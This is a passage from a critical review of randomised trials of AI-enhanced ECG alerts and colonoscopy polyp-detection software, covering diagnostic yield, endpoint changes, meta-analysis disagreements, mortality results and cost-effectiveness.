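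Clinicians also worried about the cost of scans that turned out to be normal, and about delaying more urgent scans for other patients. Some did not know how to treat a weak heart that caused no symptoms. Barry and colleagues saw no marked difference between the views of teams that had followed the advice and those that had not. The complaints therefore don't explain why some teams ordered more scans than others, but they suggest ways to raise the 49.6%, such as showing the alert during a visit.

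### Is the screening worth its cost?

Thao and colleagues combined the trial's results with a model of the rest of the patients' lives. They measured benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health and a year with illness counts for less. Each year, simulated patients can move between a normal EF, a low EF with or without treatment, heart failure and death. A low EF in the model is 40% or less, which is stricter than the trial's definition.

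The software added $386 per person to lifetime costs and 0.0139 QALYs, equal to about five days in full health. That is $27,858 per QALY, well below the $100,000 that the researchers took as the limit of good value. For outpatients alone, it was $1,651 per QALY, because the extra cost was only about $10 per person. The alerts also changed doctors' behaviour more for outpatients. Doctors scanned 49.2% of flagged outpatients when they received alerts and 30.5% when they did not.

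The five days come from the model, as EAGLE did not follow patients long enough to observe them. Thao and colleagues assumed that every diagnosed patient would take two standard heart drugs, and that treatment would reduce the yearly risk of heart failure from 9.8% to 6.5%, figures they took from earlier research. They also assumed that the software would cost $50 per ECG and that undiagnosed patients would go untreated until a doctor found the condition. If many of the patients found by the software would have done well without treatment, the benefit would be smaller.

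The study's scenario for flagged patients only shows a gain of 2.19 QALYs per person. This looks like a mistake, because the cost and QALYs listed for these patients with the software are identical to those for the whole trial population without it. The apparent mistake doesn't affect the main result. Mayo Clinic's *Research study shows the cost-effectiveness of AI-enhanced heart failure screening* discloses that the clinic and some of the researchers have a financial interest in the technology.

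### Taiwan: more disease from the same number of scans

Tsai and colleagues tested a different model on hospital inpatients treated by non-cardiologists. Between November 2022 and May 2023, they included 13,631 patients at one academic hospital in Taipei. Before the trial, they had randomly divided the hospital's possible seven-digit record numbers into two equal sets, and each patient's number determined their group. This method is cheap, and doctors could not choose a patient's group. However, the same doctor could have patients in both groups, and if this made doctors more watchful with the comparison group, the software would look less useful than it was.

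For flagged patients in the alert group, a warning immediately appeared on screen in the hospital's computer system. Doctors received no warning for the other patients. The main endpoint was a new diagnosis of an EF of 50% or less within 30 days. Doctors made this diagnosis in 1.5% of the alert group and 1.1% of the comparison group (hazard ratio 1.50, confidence interval 1.11 to 2.03).

The alert group had almost as many echocardiograms as the comparison group (1,129 and 1,140, adding up the published counts), but its scans revealed more cases (104 and 71). Among flagged patients, the alert group had fewer scans. The table compares these patients with those in EAGLE.

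| Flagged patients | EAGLE, alert | EAGLE, usual care | Taiwan, alert | Taiwan, usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number flagged | 692 | 664 | 629 | 583 |
| Had an echocardiogram | 343 (49.6%) | 253 (38.1%) | 231 (36.7%) | 248 (42.5%) |
| New diagnosis of low EF | about 135 | about 96 | 79 | 50 |
| Diagnoses as a share of those flagged | 19.5% | 14.5% | 12.6% | 8.6% |
| Diagnoses as a share of those scanned | about 39% | about 38% | 34.2% | 20.2% |

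In EAGLE, scans of flagged patients were equally likely to find a low EF in both groups, and the alert teams found more cases because they ordered more scans. In Taiwan, doctors with the alert ordered slightly fewer scans of flagged patients than doctors without it, but each scan was much more likely to find disease.

Tsai and colleagues examined visits by cardiologists to explain the extra diagnoses. Of the flagged patients, 29.3% saw a cardiologist in the alert group and 23.5% in the comparison group. Those who saw one had 96 scans and 36 cases in the alert group, against 68 scans and 17 cases in the comparison group, which accounts for 19 of the 29 extra cases. Among flagged patients who did not see a cardiologist, doctors with the alert ordered 45 fewer scans than those without it but found ten more cases. The researchers suggest that doctors in the comparison group ordered scans as a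 precaution, while those with the alert could be more selective.

This explanation is incomplete because every patient in this comparison had a flagged ECG, so the warning alone gave doctors no reason to scan one and not another. Their better choice of whom to scan must have come from something else, such as a closer examination after the warning or a cardiologist's advice, or partly from chance. The researchers devised the analysis only after seeing the data and regard it as a source of hypotheses.

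The extra diagnoses in the alert group were in patients with an EF between 31% and 50%. Among the flagged patients, doctors found 64 such people in the alert group and 33 in the comparison group. For an EF of 30% or less, the numbers were 15 and 17. Doctors apparently found the patients with the weakest hearts without the alert, perhaps because those patients were visibly ill.

The researchers also changed the main endpoint. The trial was originally registered with an endpoint of an EF of 35% or less within 90 days, and with 84,000 patients at several hospitals. The published trial used 50%, 30 days and one hospital. The researchers updated the registration only in October 2024, long after the last patient had entered. They explain that a limit of 50% is more relevant to inpatients and that 30 days was long enough. But the gain was mainly in patients with moderately weak hearts, so the original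 endpoint might have shown a smaller effect.

Deaths within 30 days were about equally common in the alert group (4.3%) and the comparison group (4.5%), with a hazard ratio of 1.00 (interval 0.84 to 1.17).

### Nigeria: a scan for every woman in one group

Peripartum cardiomyopathy is a weakening of the heart that develops late in pregnancy or in the months after birth. It is easy to overlook because breathlessness and swollen legs are also common in healthy pregnancies. Nigeria has the highest reported rate in the world, about one case in 96 deliveries. *Artificial intelligence guided screening for cardiomyopathies in an obstetric population* (Adedinsewo, Morales-Lara and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomised 1,232 women at six Nigerian teaching hospitals, all pregnant or within a year of giving birth. The analysis included the 1,195 who completed the first visit.

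The 587 women in the screening group had two AI tests. One used a digital stethoscope that records heart sounds and a simple ECG, and showed the result on a phone during the visit. This test counted as positive if the software flagged a recording from any of three positions. The other used an ordinary 12-lead ECG, with the AI result usually arriving within a week. The 608 women in the comparison group had usual care and a 12-lead ECG, from which the software estimated only their age and sex. The researchers included this ECG so that both groups received some extra attention.

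Screening with the stethoscope identified 24 women (4.1%) with an EF below 50%, compared with 12 (2.0%) under usual care. The odds ratio was 2.12 (confidence interval 1.05 to 4.27), and screening found one extra case for every 47 women screened. The 12-lead ECG identified 20 women (3.4%) when read by the version of the Mayo Clinic model cleared for sale in the United States, an odds ratio of 1.75 compared with usual care, and 18 when read by the original 2019 model. The confidence intervals for both 12-lead results included 1, so the AI-ECG on its own did not produce a clear gain.

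Every woman in the screening group had an echocardiogram at the first visit, whatever the software reported, because the researchers wanted to measure the software's accuracy. Women in the comparison group had one only if their doctor asked for it. To limit the effect of this difference, Adedinsewo and colleagues counted a case in the screening group only if the software had also flagged the woman.

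That rule excluded very few cases. At the first visit, the scans found 23 women with a low EF, and the stethoscope had flagged 22 of them. Usual care found 11 in the comparison group at that stage. A trial without the software, comparing a scan for everyone with scans at the doctor's discretion, would therefore have found 23 cases against 11, so the extra scans alone would have produced almost exactly the main result.

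The software could still be useful, since a hospital could scan the 122 flagged women instead of all 587 and miss only one case. Of those 122 women, 22 had a low EF, a PPV of 18%. But outside a trial, a doctor would need to order each flagged woman's scan, and she would have to attend and perhaps pay for it. If only half of the 24 women had been scanned, as in EAGLE, screening would have found about 12 cases, the same number as usual care. Doctors would have found some of the remaining women by their symptoms, so the likely total lies between 12 and 24. Finding just four fewer cases would have made the difference non-significant, since the 12-lead result of 20 against 12 was not significant.

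The groups may not have been equally ill either. When the researchers later ran the 12-lead software on the comparison group's ECGs, it flagged 7.3% of them, compared with 5.2% in the screening group. Chance could explain the difference, but if anything, the comparison group had more undiagnosed disease, which would mean usual care missed even more of it than the main result suggests.

Twelve women died in the screening group and three in the comparison group. The hazard ratio was 4.20, but with so few deaths the interval ran from 1.18 to 14.87. Five of the deaths in the screening group and all three in the comparison group had cardiovascular causes. Most of the others were due to kidney failure, infection or unknown causes, and a stethoscope reading is unlikely to have caused them. Nigeria has no national register of deaths, so the researchers relied on hospital records and phone calls to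 families. Hospital records showed four deaths in the screening group and two in the comparison group, while phone calls revealed eight and one. Adedinsewo and colleagues suggest that families who knew the study staff better were more willing to report a death, which is reasonable, though nobody can confirm it. The figures give no sign that screening saved lives.

### Alerts for atrial fibrillation and liver disease

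*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled ECGs for Atrial Fibrillation Identification and Enhanced Oral Anticoagulant Adoption (2025)* describes a trial at two Taiwanese hospitals that also counted prescriptions. The researchers randomised 233 doctors who were not cardiologists, 120 to receive alerts and 113 to give usual care. Together the doctors treated 17,817 emergency patients and inpatients. The software alerted a doctor when it found atrial fibrillation in a patient who had other risk factors for stroke, had no earlier diagnosis of atrial fibrillation and was not taking an anticoagulant. It found 275 such patients in the alert group and 245 in the usual-care group.

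Within 90 days of leaving hospital, 23.3% of flagged patients in the alert group had a prescription for a modern anticoagulant, compared with 12.0% in the comparison group (hazard ratio 1.85, interval 1.11 to 3.07). That is about one extra prescription for every nine alerts. Lin and colleagues also report that doctors diagnosed atrial fibrillation in 47.8% of flagged patients with the alert and 36.0% without it. Even with the alert, more than half of flagged patients had no diagnosis and more than three-quarters had no such prescription.

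Of the trial's four main endpoints, prescriptions and diagnoses rose, but echocardiograms and cardiologist visits did not change significantly. Testing four endpoints makes it more likely that at least one will look positive by chance, so the result for prescriptions is more convincing than the result for diagnoses, whose interval begins at 1.03.

Because anticoagulants prevent strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an extra prescription is closer to a health benefit than an extra scan is. But the rates of stroke and death were similar in the two groups, and 520 flagged patients are too few to show a realistic difference in either. Anticoagulants also cause bleeding, which was not among the trial's listed endpoints.

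ECG models can also detect disease outside the heart, and Lin and colleagues list cirrhosis among the conditions that researchers have trained them to find. The Mayo Clinic tested this approach in a randomised trial, DULCE, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2025. Doctors rarely have the liver in mind when they order an ECG, so an alert may lead to a diagnosis that nobody was looking for.

### Why two pooled analyses disagree

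Two 2026 reviews combined the results for low EF and reached different conclusions. Ahmed and colleagues found that AI screening raised new diagnoses by 36%, while Ong and colleagues found no significant effect. One trial, in which British general practices received AI stethoscopes, accounts for the difference.

| Analysis | Trials pooled | Risk ratio (95% interval) | I² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | EAGLE, Taiwan inpatients, Nigeria | 1.36 (1.12–1.64) | 0% |
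| Ong and colleagues, main analysis | The same three and the British trial | 1.22 (0.70–2.14) | 90% |
| Ong and colleagues, without the British trial | EAGLE, Taiwan inpatients, Nigeria | 1.36 (1.00–1.85) | 0% |

I² estimates how much of the variation between trial results reflects real differences between the trials rather than chance. At 0% the results differ no more than chance would explain, and at 90% they clearly conflict. The British trial covered about 1.55 million people and had a ratio of 0.94, slightly in favour of usual care. Unlike the other trials, it measured new diagnoses of heart failure recorded across whole practices after they received the stethoscopes. An average of such different trials has little meaning. When the two reviews use the same three trials, their results match exactly.

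The interval given by Ong and colleagues is wider and starts at 1.00, because they used a statistical method that allows for more uncertainty when there are few trials. That caution is appropriate for three trials with such different patients. The I² of 0% is weak evidence that the trials agree, because variation is hard to detect with only three trials. The relative gains are similar, but the number of people screened for each extra case was about 200 in EAGLE, 210 in Taiwan and 47 in Nigeria.

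Both reviews contain errors. The summary table by Ong and colleagues gives a risk ratio of 1.36 from three trials, but labels it "4 trials" and lists the patient numbers for all four. Ahmed and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence on new diagnoses as high in their text and low in their table. The low rating is more convincing, and it matches the one by Ong and colleagues. According to the notes to the table, clinicians knew which patients had the software, the trials defined a low EF differently, and the Nigerian trial combined the ECG with a stethoscope.

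Ahmed and colleagues also miscounted the clusters in EAGLE. Patients of the same team tend to resemble each other and receive similar care, so 22,641 patients in teams provide less information than 22,641 patients randomised one by one. To correct for this, statisticians divide the number of patients by a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (average number of patients per cluster − 1) × ICC

In EAGLE, the intracluster correlation coefficient (ICC), which measures how alike patients in one cluster are, was 0.0017. Ahmed and colleagues used the 45 clinics and hospitals as clusters, which gives 503 patients per cluster, a design effect of 1.85 and an effective total of 12,216 patients. But EAGLE's researchers had randomised 120 teams, averaging 189 patients each, so the correct design effect is about 1.32 and the effective total about 17,157.

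The mistake makes little difference, and the review already seems to include the corrected result. Its certainty table lists 31,983 participants, exactly 17,157 plus the patients in the other two trials, and a risk ratio of 1.35 (interval 1.14 to 1.60). Ahmed and colleagues apparently calculated the result both ways and did not update every part of the review.

The pooled figure of about 1.35 is a fair summary of the three trials, but it is not an estimate of the effect of ECG alerts in general. If the Nigerian result mainly reflects the extra echocardiograms, the evidence for the alert comes from EAGLE and the Taiwanese hospital trial. Those two trials contributed most of the patients, and their results of 1.32 and 1.50 are close to the pooled figure.

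### From a diagnosis to a longer life

Thao and colleagues report that 95.3% of the patients diagnosed in EAGLE were prescribed at least one relevant drug, and 91.3% were prescribed a beta-blocker. Doctors also prescribe many of these drugs for high blood pressure, so some patients may have been taking them before the scan. The figures therefore don't show how many patients started treatment because of an alert.

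EAGLE counted diagnoses within 90 days and the Taiwanese trial within 30. Some patients in the comparison groups would have had a scan a few months later, when symptoms appeared, so the gain includes both earlier diagnoses and diagnoses that would otherwise never have happened. An earlier diagnosis can prevent damage to the heart, but it can also just lengthen the time a patient lives with the diagnosis, without changing the date of death. Doctors call this lead time, and Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that the trials cannot rule it out.

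The equal death rates in Taiwan also do not show whether the extra diagnoses helped patients. The alerts led to 33 extra diagnoses in a group of 6,840 patients, about 294 of whom died within 30 days. Even if treatment had saved one in ten of those 33 people within a month, which is very optimistic, that would mean about three fewer deaths, far too few to detect.

By the same arithmetic, a trial of low-EF alerts would need to be enormous to measure survival directly. If alerts add one diagnosis per 200 patients and treatment saves one in ten of those diagnosed, one patient in 2,000 benefits. With a background death rate of 4.4%, a trial would need about 2.6 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Researchers can reduce that number by enrolling only flagged patients, following them for years, or counting hospital stays for heart failure as well as deaths.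 The one ECG trial with death as its main endpoint directed its alerts at hospital patients in danger from any cause, a group with a higher death rate.

*Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* notes that neither EAGLE nor the Taiwanese trial was designed to show later benefits to patients, and calls for trials that measure hospital stays for heart failure, quality of life and survival. Two more randomised trials of AI-ECG for low EF, AIM ECG-AI and ELEGANT, are under way, but neither had reported results when Ahmed and colleagues updated their search on 20 September 2026. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools* describes another trial, HEART-AI, which tests whether software that screens for several kinds of structural heart disease can double the rate of diagnosis within 90 days. Its main outcomes are the number of diagnoses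 and the time until an echocardiogram.

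## ECG trials that measured treatment delay and death

Two other randomised trials from Taiwan measured outcomes closer to patient benefit than an extra diagnosis of low EF. ARISE, published in *NEJM AI* in 2024, tested an alert for STEMI and measured how soon doctors reopened the blocked artery. A trial published in *Nature Medicine* the same year tested an alert for patients at risk of dying from any cause, and its main endpoint was death within 90 days. Researchers from the National Defense Medical Center in Taipei led both trials. Several of them also wrote the review by Lin and colleagues, so its favourable account of the trials is not independent.

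### ARISE: an alert to the cardiologist on duty

In a STEMI, a clot blocks one of the arteries that feed the heart, and the muscle beyond it starts to die. A cardiologist threads a thin tube to the blockage and inflates a small balloon there to let the blood through. Door-to-balloon time is the number of minutes from the patient's arrival at hospital until the balloon is inflated. According to UC Davis Health's *New study finds AI model improves heart attack detection* (2025), the risk of death is about three times higher when treatment takes longer than 90 minutes. Patients who arrive in shock or with a puzzling ECG tend to wait longer, so part of that difference probably comes from the patients themselves and would remain if the delay were cut.

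2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence assisted electrocardiogram interpretation improves door to balloon time* describes usual care in ARISE. The doctor who first saw the patient read the ECG with the help of an automatic interpretation from Philips, then decided whether to call a cardiologist. Lin and colleagues report that only 12.9% of the Philips warnings were correct (the positive predictive value, or PPV). In the alert group, a deep network read each ECG in real time and sent an alarm to the front-line doctor and the cardiologist on duty at once, so the cardiologist did not have to wait for a call.

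Published figures for the new alarm's PPV differ. The American College of Cardiology's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Rapid Identification of ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction With Electrocardiogram* (2023) gives 88.0%, while Lin and colleagues give 89.5% in their text and 62.0% in a table that lists the condition as STEMI with total occlusion. The lower figure apparently counts an alarm as correct only if the artery was completely blocked. Together with the published sensitivity of 87.0%, the 62.0% figure is consistent with about 108 alarms in the alert group over a year, 67 of them correct, and ten missed cases.

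Even a PPV of 62.0% is high for such a rare condition. Fewer than four in 1,000 of these patients had a STEMI, so it was rarer than low EF among the Taiwanese outpatients. The STEMI alarm was still right far more often than the low-EF alarm because its specificity was 99.8%. At the outpatient model's specificity of 93.8%, only about one STEMI alarm in 20 would have been correct. Lin and colleagues think the high PPV encouraged cardiologists to respond even late at night, which is plausible because repeated false alarms would probably make doctors slower to respond.

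ARISE was a cluster-randomised trial that assigned patients by date, so everyone who had an ECG on a given day had the same kind of care (MDedge, *AI-ECG gets STEMI patients to cath lab sooner*). This suits a duty rota, because nobody has to remember which patients the software covers. Clustering also reduced statistical power very little here. STEMIs occurred about twice every five days, so most dates had one case or none, which left little correlation within clusters to correct for.

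The trial's drawback is that the cardiologists knew which group they were treating each day, according to 2 Minute Medicine, although the American College of Cardiology's summary describes the trial as blinded. The same 20 cardiologists treated both groups. Treatment times are hard to bias when recording them, but doctors who knew they were testing a faster system could still have worked faster.

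### Fourteen minutes, measured in 132 patients

The trial covered 43,234 adults who had an ECG in the emergency department or on a ward and had not undergone coronary angiography (X-ray imaging of the heart's arteries) in the previous three days. The main comparison, of door-to-balloon times in the emergency department, included only 67 patients in the alert group and 65 under usual care, or about one in every 330 people in the trial.

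| Outcome in ARISE | Alert | Usual care | p value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median door-to-balloon time, emergency patients | 82.0 min | 96.0 min | 0.002 |
| Median time from ECG to balloon, emergency and ward patients | 78.0 min | 83.6 min | 0.011 |
| Time from ECG to catheter laboratory (conference report) | 43.3 min | 52.3 min | 0.003 |
| EF (conference report) | 45.0% | 47.5% | 0.49 |
| Length of hospital stay (conference report) | 5.0 days | 5.0 days | 0.85 |

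Given the p values, chance alone is unlikely to have produced the shorter times, but the size of the gain is less certain. With about 65 patients per group, a few more night-time arrivals in one group could shift its median by some minutes, because the team may have to come in from home at night.

The alert can only shorten the time after the ECG, because the software needs an ECG to read. The time from ECG to balloon was 5.6 minutes shorter with the alert, but the time from arrival to balloon was 14 minutes shorter. The first figure includes ward patients, and medians from different groups don't subtract neatly, but there were few ward patients. Some of the 14 minutes may therefore have come from a shorter wait before the ECG. A gain of between six and 14 minutes is a safer estimate than the headline figure.

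The researchers also changed the main endpoint. MedPath's *Artificial Intelligence Based Rapid Identification of ST-elevation Myocardial Infarction Using Electrocardiogram (ARISE)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists the time from ECG to angiography as the main outcome and door-to-balloon time as a secondary one. The published trial has the two balloon times as its main endpoints. The change made the largest of the three gains the headline result, but it did not turn a negative trial into a positive one, because the conference report found a gain of nine minutes on a measure very close to the registered one.

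MDedge reports that 6.5% of patients with a clinically suspected STEMI in the alert group did not have angiography, compared with 15.8% under usual care (odds ratio 0.37, interval 0.14 to 0.94).

None of the measures of the patients' condition improved. EF, length of stay, and peak blood levels of troponin and creatine kinase, two proteins that leak from damaged heart muscle, were similar in both groups. The trial was far too small to show whether faster treatment prevents deaths. If 8% of STEMI patients die and faster treatment prevents one in five of those deaths, a trial would need about 4,100 STEMI patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the rate of ARISE, about 67 per group in a year, one hospital would need some 60 years to enrol that many.

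Two small non-randomised studies also found shorter times. Chin-Sheng Lin, who presented the ARISE results, told MDedge he expected the shorter times to save lives, but that a larger study would have to show it. Brahmajee Nallamothu, a cardiologist at the University of Michigan who took no part in the trial, told MDedge the gain was "enormous" and saw large implications for areas with few resources. ARISE took place at a major hospital, so its results don't show how the alert would work where the nearest cardiologist is an hour away.

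A STEMI alert also misses many people with a blocked artery. Lin and colleagues cite an estimate that only 43.6% of patients with a complete blockage show the ECG change that defines a STEMI. Newer models are designed to detect the blockage itself. One detected 80.6% of cases, compared with 73.0% for expert cardiologists and 32.5% for the usual ECG criteria, although its specificity was slightly lower than theirs. If such a model worked as well in live clinical use, it could speed up treatment for people who now wait because their ECG does not fit the STEMI definition. ARISE did not measure the delay for these patients.

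### A warning without a diagnosis

The mortality trial tested a much broader alert, based on a deep-learning model that scored each patient's risk of dying soon from any cause. Eric Topol, a cardiologist who writes a newsletter on medical research, describes the score as a combination of ECG and clinical features. The researchers set the alert threshold at the 95th percentile, so only patients with the highest 5% of risk scores would trigger a warning.

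*Applying an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiographic System for Reducing Mortality*, a conference abstract by Lin, Lin and Liu, reports that 709 of 8,001 patients in the alert group and 688 of 7,964 in the comparison group were above that threshold. That is nearly 9% of each group, more than the 5% the threshold would suggest. The trial's patients may have been sicker than the people used to derive the percentiles, or may have had several ECGs each and so several chances to exceed the threshold.

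The researchers recruited 39 attending physicians in emergency and inpatient departments and randomised their patients individually, so each doctor could have patients in both groups. When a patient in the alert group crossed the threshold, the doctor received a message by phone. It identified the patient, reported a high risk of mortality and asked the doctor to "intensively attend to patient's conditions", according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Applying an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiographic System for Reducing Mortality*, a copy of the registry entry. It also linked to the ECG and the prediction. Doctors received no message about low-risk patients in the alert group but could look up their scores in the record. They treated the comparison group as usual.

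The message contained no diagnosis and recommended no particular test or treatment. In *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?*, an article by Merschel for American Heart Association News, Chin Lin, who led the research, explains that the researchers did not know what doctors should do after such an alert, so they asked doctors to take it seriously and choose the best care themselves. As with a low-EF alert, doctors could not check the warning against the ECG.

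The registry describes the trial as single-blind. The doctors received the messages, so only the patients or the people who recorded the outcomes can have been blinded.

### About 56 fewer deaths

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (*Nature Medicine*, 2024) reported that 3.6% of patients in the alert group died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% in the comparison group (hazard ratio 0.83, confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). Among flagged patients, the hazard ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90). The table converts the published percentages into approximate numbers of deaths.

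| Deaths within 90 days | Alert | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | about 288 of 8,001 (3.6%) | about 342 of 7,964 (4.3%) |
| Flagged patients | about 113 of 709 (16.0%) | about 158 of 688 (23.0%) |
| Patients not flagged | about 175 of 7,292 (2.4%) | about 184 of 7,276 (2.5%) |
| Cardiac deaths among flagged patients | one or two (0.2%) | 16 or 17 (2.4%) |

The difference of 0.7 percentage points means one death averted for every 143 patients who had an ECG. If the alert group had died at the comparison group's rate, it would have had about 344 deaths, 56 more than the actual 288. The same calculation for the 709 flagged patients gives about 50 more deaths, so nearly all of the benefit was in the 9% whose doctors received a warning by text message. In that group, one death was averted for every 14 alerts.

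Doctors in the comparison group never saw the score, so that group's outcomes also show how well the score predicted death. The software flagged 9% of the group, and these patients died at about nine times the rate of the others. They accounted for 46% of the deaths, so more than half were among patients the software had not flagged.

Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, rated the trial as having a low risk of bias in every category they assessed. It was the only randomised trial among the nine studies in their review with death as its main endpoint. They still rated the certainty of the evidence on outcomes that matter to patients as low, partly because the benefit was mainly in a subgroup.

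That last objection is weak. Subgroup results are suspect when researchers search many groups afterwards and report the one that looks best. Here the researchers planned the analysis in advance, and the software scored patients in both trial arms by the same rule, so the comparison among flagged patients is still randomised. No warning was sent about the other 91%, so an effect spread evenly over all patients would have been much harder to explain. Lin, Lin and Liu also report a test of whether the alert's effect differed between flagged and unflagged patients by more than chance would allow (p = 0.026).

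The fall in cardiac deaths among flagged patients, from 2.4% to 0.2%, is the trial's most striking result and one of its least reliable. Chin Lin called the results "shocking" in Merschel's article, which describes a drop of more than 90%. The hazard ratio was 0.07, but its confidence interval ran from 0.01 to 0.56 because the alert group had only one or two deaths. The 2.4% and 0.2% figures don't match any whole number of deaths exactly, probably because they come from survival curves that allow for patients who dropped out of follow-up.

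Cardiac deaths also account for only about 15 of the 50 deaths averted among flagged patients. The other 35 or so were deaths from different or unknown causes, the rate of which fell from about 20.6% to 15.8%. An ECG warning has no obvious connection with deaths from causes such as infection or cancer, so either the alerts led to better care in general or some of the difference in deaths is due to chance.

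### What could have saved them?

According to Lin, Lin and Liu, doctors gave flagged patients more intensive care in the alert group than in the comparison group. They also treated abnormal heart rhythms more often and ordered more echocardiograms and more tests of electrolytes, the salts in the blood. An abnormal potassium level, for example, can stop the heart, and doctors can correct it within hours. So there are plausible ways the alert could have improved survival, but the exact mechanism remains unclear, according to the published paper.

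In Merschel's article, Chin Lin says that doctors already give intensive care to patients who are plainly in a critical condition, and that the alert helps those whose illness is less obvious by making the doctor look again. This would also explain why a warning alone was enough, since the doctors knew how to treat these patients but had not realised how ill they were.

Rohan Khera, a cardiologist at Yale who was not involved, praised the randomised design but doubted that the predictions caused the benefit. He told Merschel that doctors spent more time with some patients and tested them more, and that closely watched patients tend to do better. Chin Lin could fairly answer that the alert is meant to prompt closer watching, since doctors cannot watch every patient that closely and the software identified those with the most to gain.

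The disagreement is about whether the ECG model is needed for that choice. A much simpler rule based on age, pulse, blood pressure and a few blood tests might pick out nearly the same people. The trial cannot settle this because it compared an alert only with no alert. It would have needed a third group, whose doctors received equally urgent messages based on a simple rule. Chin Lin's statement to Merschel that AI is "much better than doctors" at spotting early signs of death also goes beyond the trial, which did not test doctors' predictions.

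A study of another kind of alert gives some support to the idea that alerts can reduce deaths. Taj and colleagues describe a programme in 19 American hospitals that calculated a risk score every hour from patients' records. Nurses at a remote centre reviewed the scores and called a rapid response team when they were worried. Deaths within 30 days of an alert were 16% lower than at hospitals that had not yet started the programme. The hospitals were not randomised, so other differences between them may have contributed. Even with trained nurses and a fixed response, the reduction was about half the 31% found among flagged patients in the Taiwanese trial. This is a reason to expect a smaller effect if others repeat that trial.

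### How firm is the result?

The upper end of the confidence interval is 0.99, and by a rough calculation, fewer than ten additional deaths in the alert group would have pushed it past 1. The data are compatible with anything from a 30% reduction in deaths, or about one death averted per 80 patients, to a 1% reduction, or about one per 2,300. The result for flagged patients is further from 1 and better supports the claim that the alert had some effect.

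Knowing which patients had alerts could not bias a count of deaths, but it may have affected care. As in the inpatient low-EF trial, doctors may have watched the comparison group more closely too, hiding part of the effect. The effect could also have been exaggerated if patients with alerts took up limited intensive care beds and doctors' time that equally sick patients without alerts needed. A doctor used to receiving warnings might also take the lack of one as reassurance, forgetting that the patient was in the comparison group. Randomising whole hospitals or dates, as in ARISE, would avoid much of this problem.

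Hadida Barzilai and colleagues report that several of the mortality trial's authors declared financial benefits from the AI-ECG system, while no such interests were declared for ARISE. According to Merschel's article, 14 military hospitals in Taiwan were already using the system when the researchers presented their first results at a conference in November 2023, before the full paper came out. Financial interests don't make the death counts wrong, but they make a trial by people with no stake in the product more valuable.

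The result most needs replication. Taj and colleagues, who searched up to the end of May 2026, found no other randomised trial in internal medicine with death as its main endpoint. The equal death rates in the inpatient trial by Tsai and colleagues neither confirm nor contradict the result, since that trial used an alert for low EF and followed patients for only 30 days. Models that predict death from an ECG also tend to be less accurate on patients from other hospitals, so a hospital in another country would have to check the alert threshold on its own patients before using it.

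Topol made the strongest case for the trial when it came out. He had just helped review 88 randomised trials of medical AI. Most had intermediate endpoints, such as the detection of a polyp, and none had been designed mainly to reduce deaths. He compared the seven lives saved per 100 flagged patients with the most effective treatments in medicine, such as statins for people who already have heart disease. The comparison is generous, because statins have been tested in many large trials and the seven per 100 applies to a group in which 23% would otherwise have died within three months. Topol is right, though, that the endpoint sets this trial apart. It measured deaths directly, so the remaining questions are whether the benefit was real and whether it would happen again.

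### The price of a death averted

Hsieh, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Economic analysis of an AI-enabled ECG alert system*, calculated costs from the trial hospitals' records, from the point of view of Taiwan's health payer. Over 90 days, care cost an average of $6,204 per patient in the alert group and $5,803 in the comparison group. Spending on drugs and intensive care was higher with the alert. At an extra $401 per patient and one death averted for every 143 patients, the cost is about $57,000 per death averted. The published figure, calculated without rounding, is $59,500.

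The interval around that figure is −$4,657 to $385,950. At the lower end, the alert would save money as well as lives. Each death averted would cost more than six times the central estimate at the upper end. The interval is wide because the size of the reduction in deaths is uncertain, and a smaller reduction spreads the same extra spending over fewer averted deaths.

Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the alert is probably good value, but the probability reaches 95% only if the payer is willing to spend at least $409,321 per death averted. *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection* notes that this is just above the range Hsieh and colleagues considered acceptable, $232,638 to $398,808. They derived that range from what Taiwan is willing to pay for a QALY, because there is no accepted price for a death averted.

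A cost per death averted also leaves out how long the survivors live. At $59,500 per death averted, a year of life costs $11,900 if survivors gain an average of five years in full health, but $119,000 if they gain only six months. Many of the flagged patients were very ill, and both the trial's main endpoint and the cost analysis stop at 90 days.

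## Colonoscopy trials that compared two groups of patients

Most CADe trials are parallel-group trials. Researchers randomise patients to a colonoscopy with or without the polyp-marking software, and each patient has one examination. They then compare the adenoma detection rate (ADR) of the two groups. About the same share of patients in each group should have an adenoma, so if the ADR is clearly higher in one group, its endoscopists probably missed fewer of the patients who had one.

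### What else can change the ADR

The endoscopist nearly always knows whether the software is on, which can affect withdrawal time, the minutes spent drawing the tube back while inspecting the bowel. Slower inspection finds more adenomas, so several trials set a minimum withdrawal time of six minutes. Antzoulas and colleagues describe a four-group trial in which the ADR was 21.3% with CADe alone and 30.6% when a second program also monitored how fast the endoscopist withdrew the tube.

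Extra inspection time distorts a trial's results when endoscopists slow down only because they know they are testing the software. If an endoscopist instead stops to check a box drawn by the software and removes an adenoma there, the extra time is not a distortion, because the software caused both the delay and the discovery.

Extra vigilance can also raise the ADR without adding time. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* cites a study in which endoscopists withdrew more slowly and found more adenomas when they knew they were being timed. If endoscopists try harder in both groups, they leave less for the software to add. If they try harder only with the software on, perhaps to compete with it, the software looks better than it is. They may also relax and rely on the software's boxes to find lesions. Aasma Shaukat, who has studied CADe, compared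 it to a spellchecker in an interview with MDedge: doctors can ignore it, and trials seldom record what they thought of it.

The gain from the software also depends on the endoscopist's baseline ADR, the rate without it. If a doctor overlooks very little, the software has almost nothing left to find. Many researchers whose trials showed no gain have offered this explanation.

### The early gains

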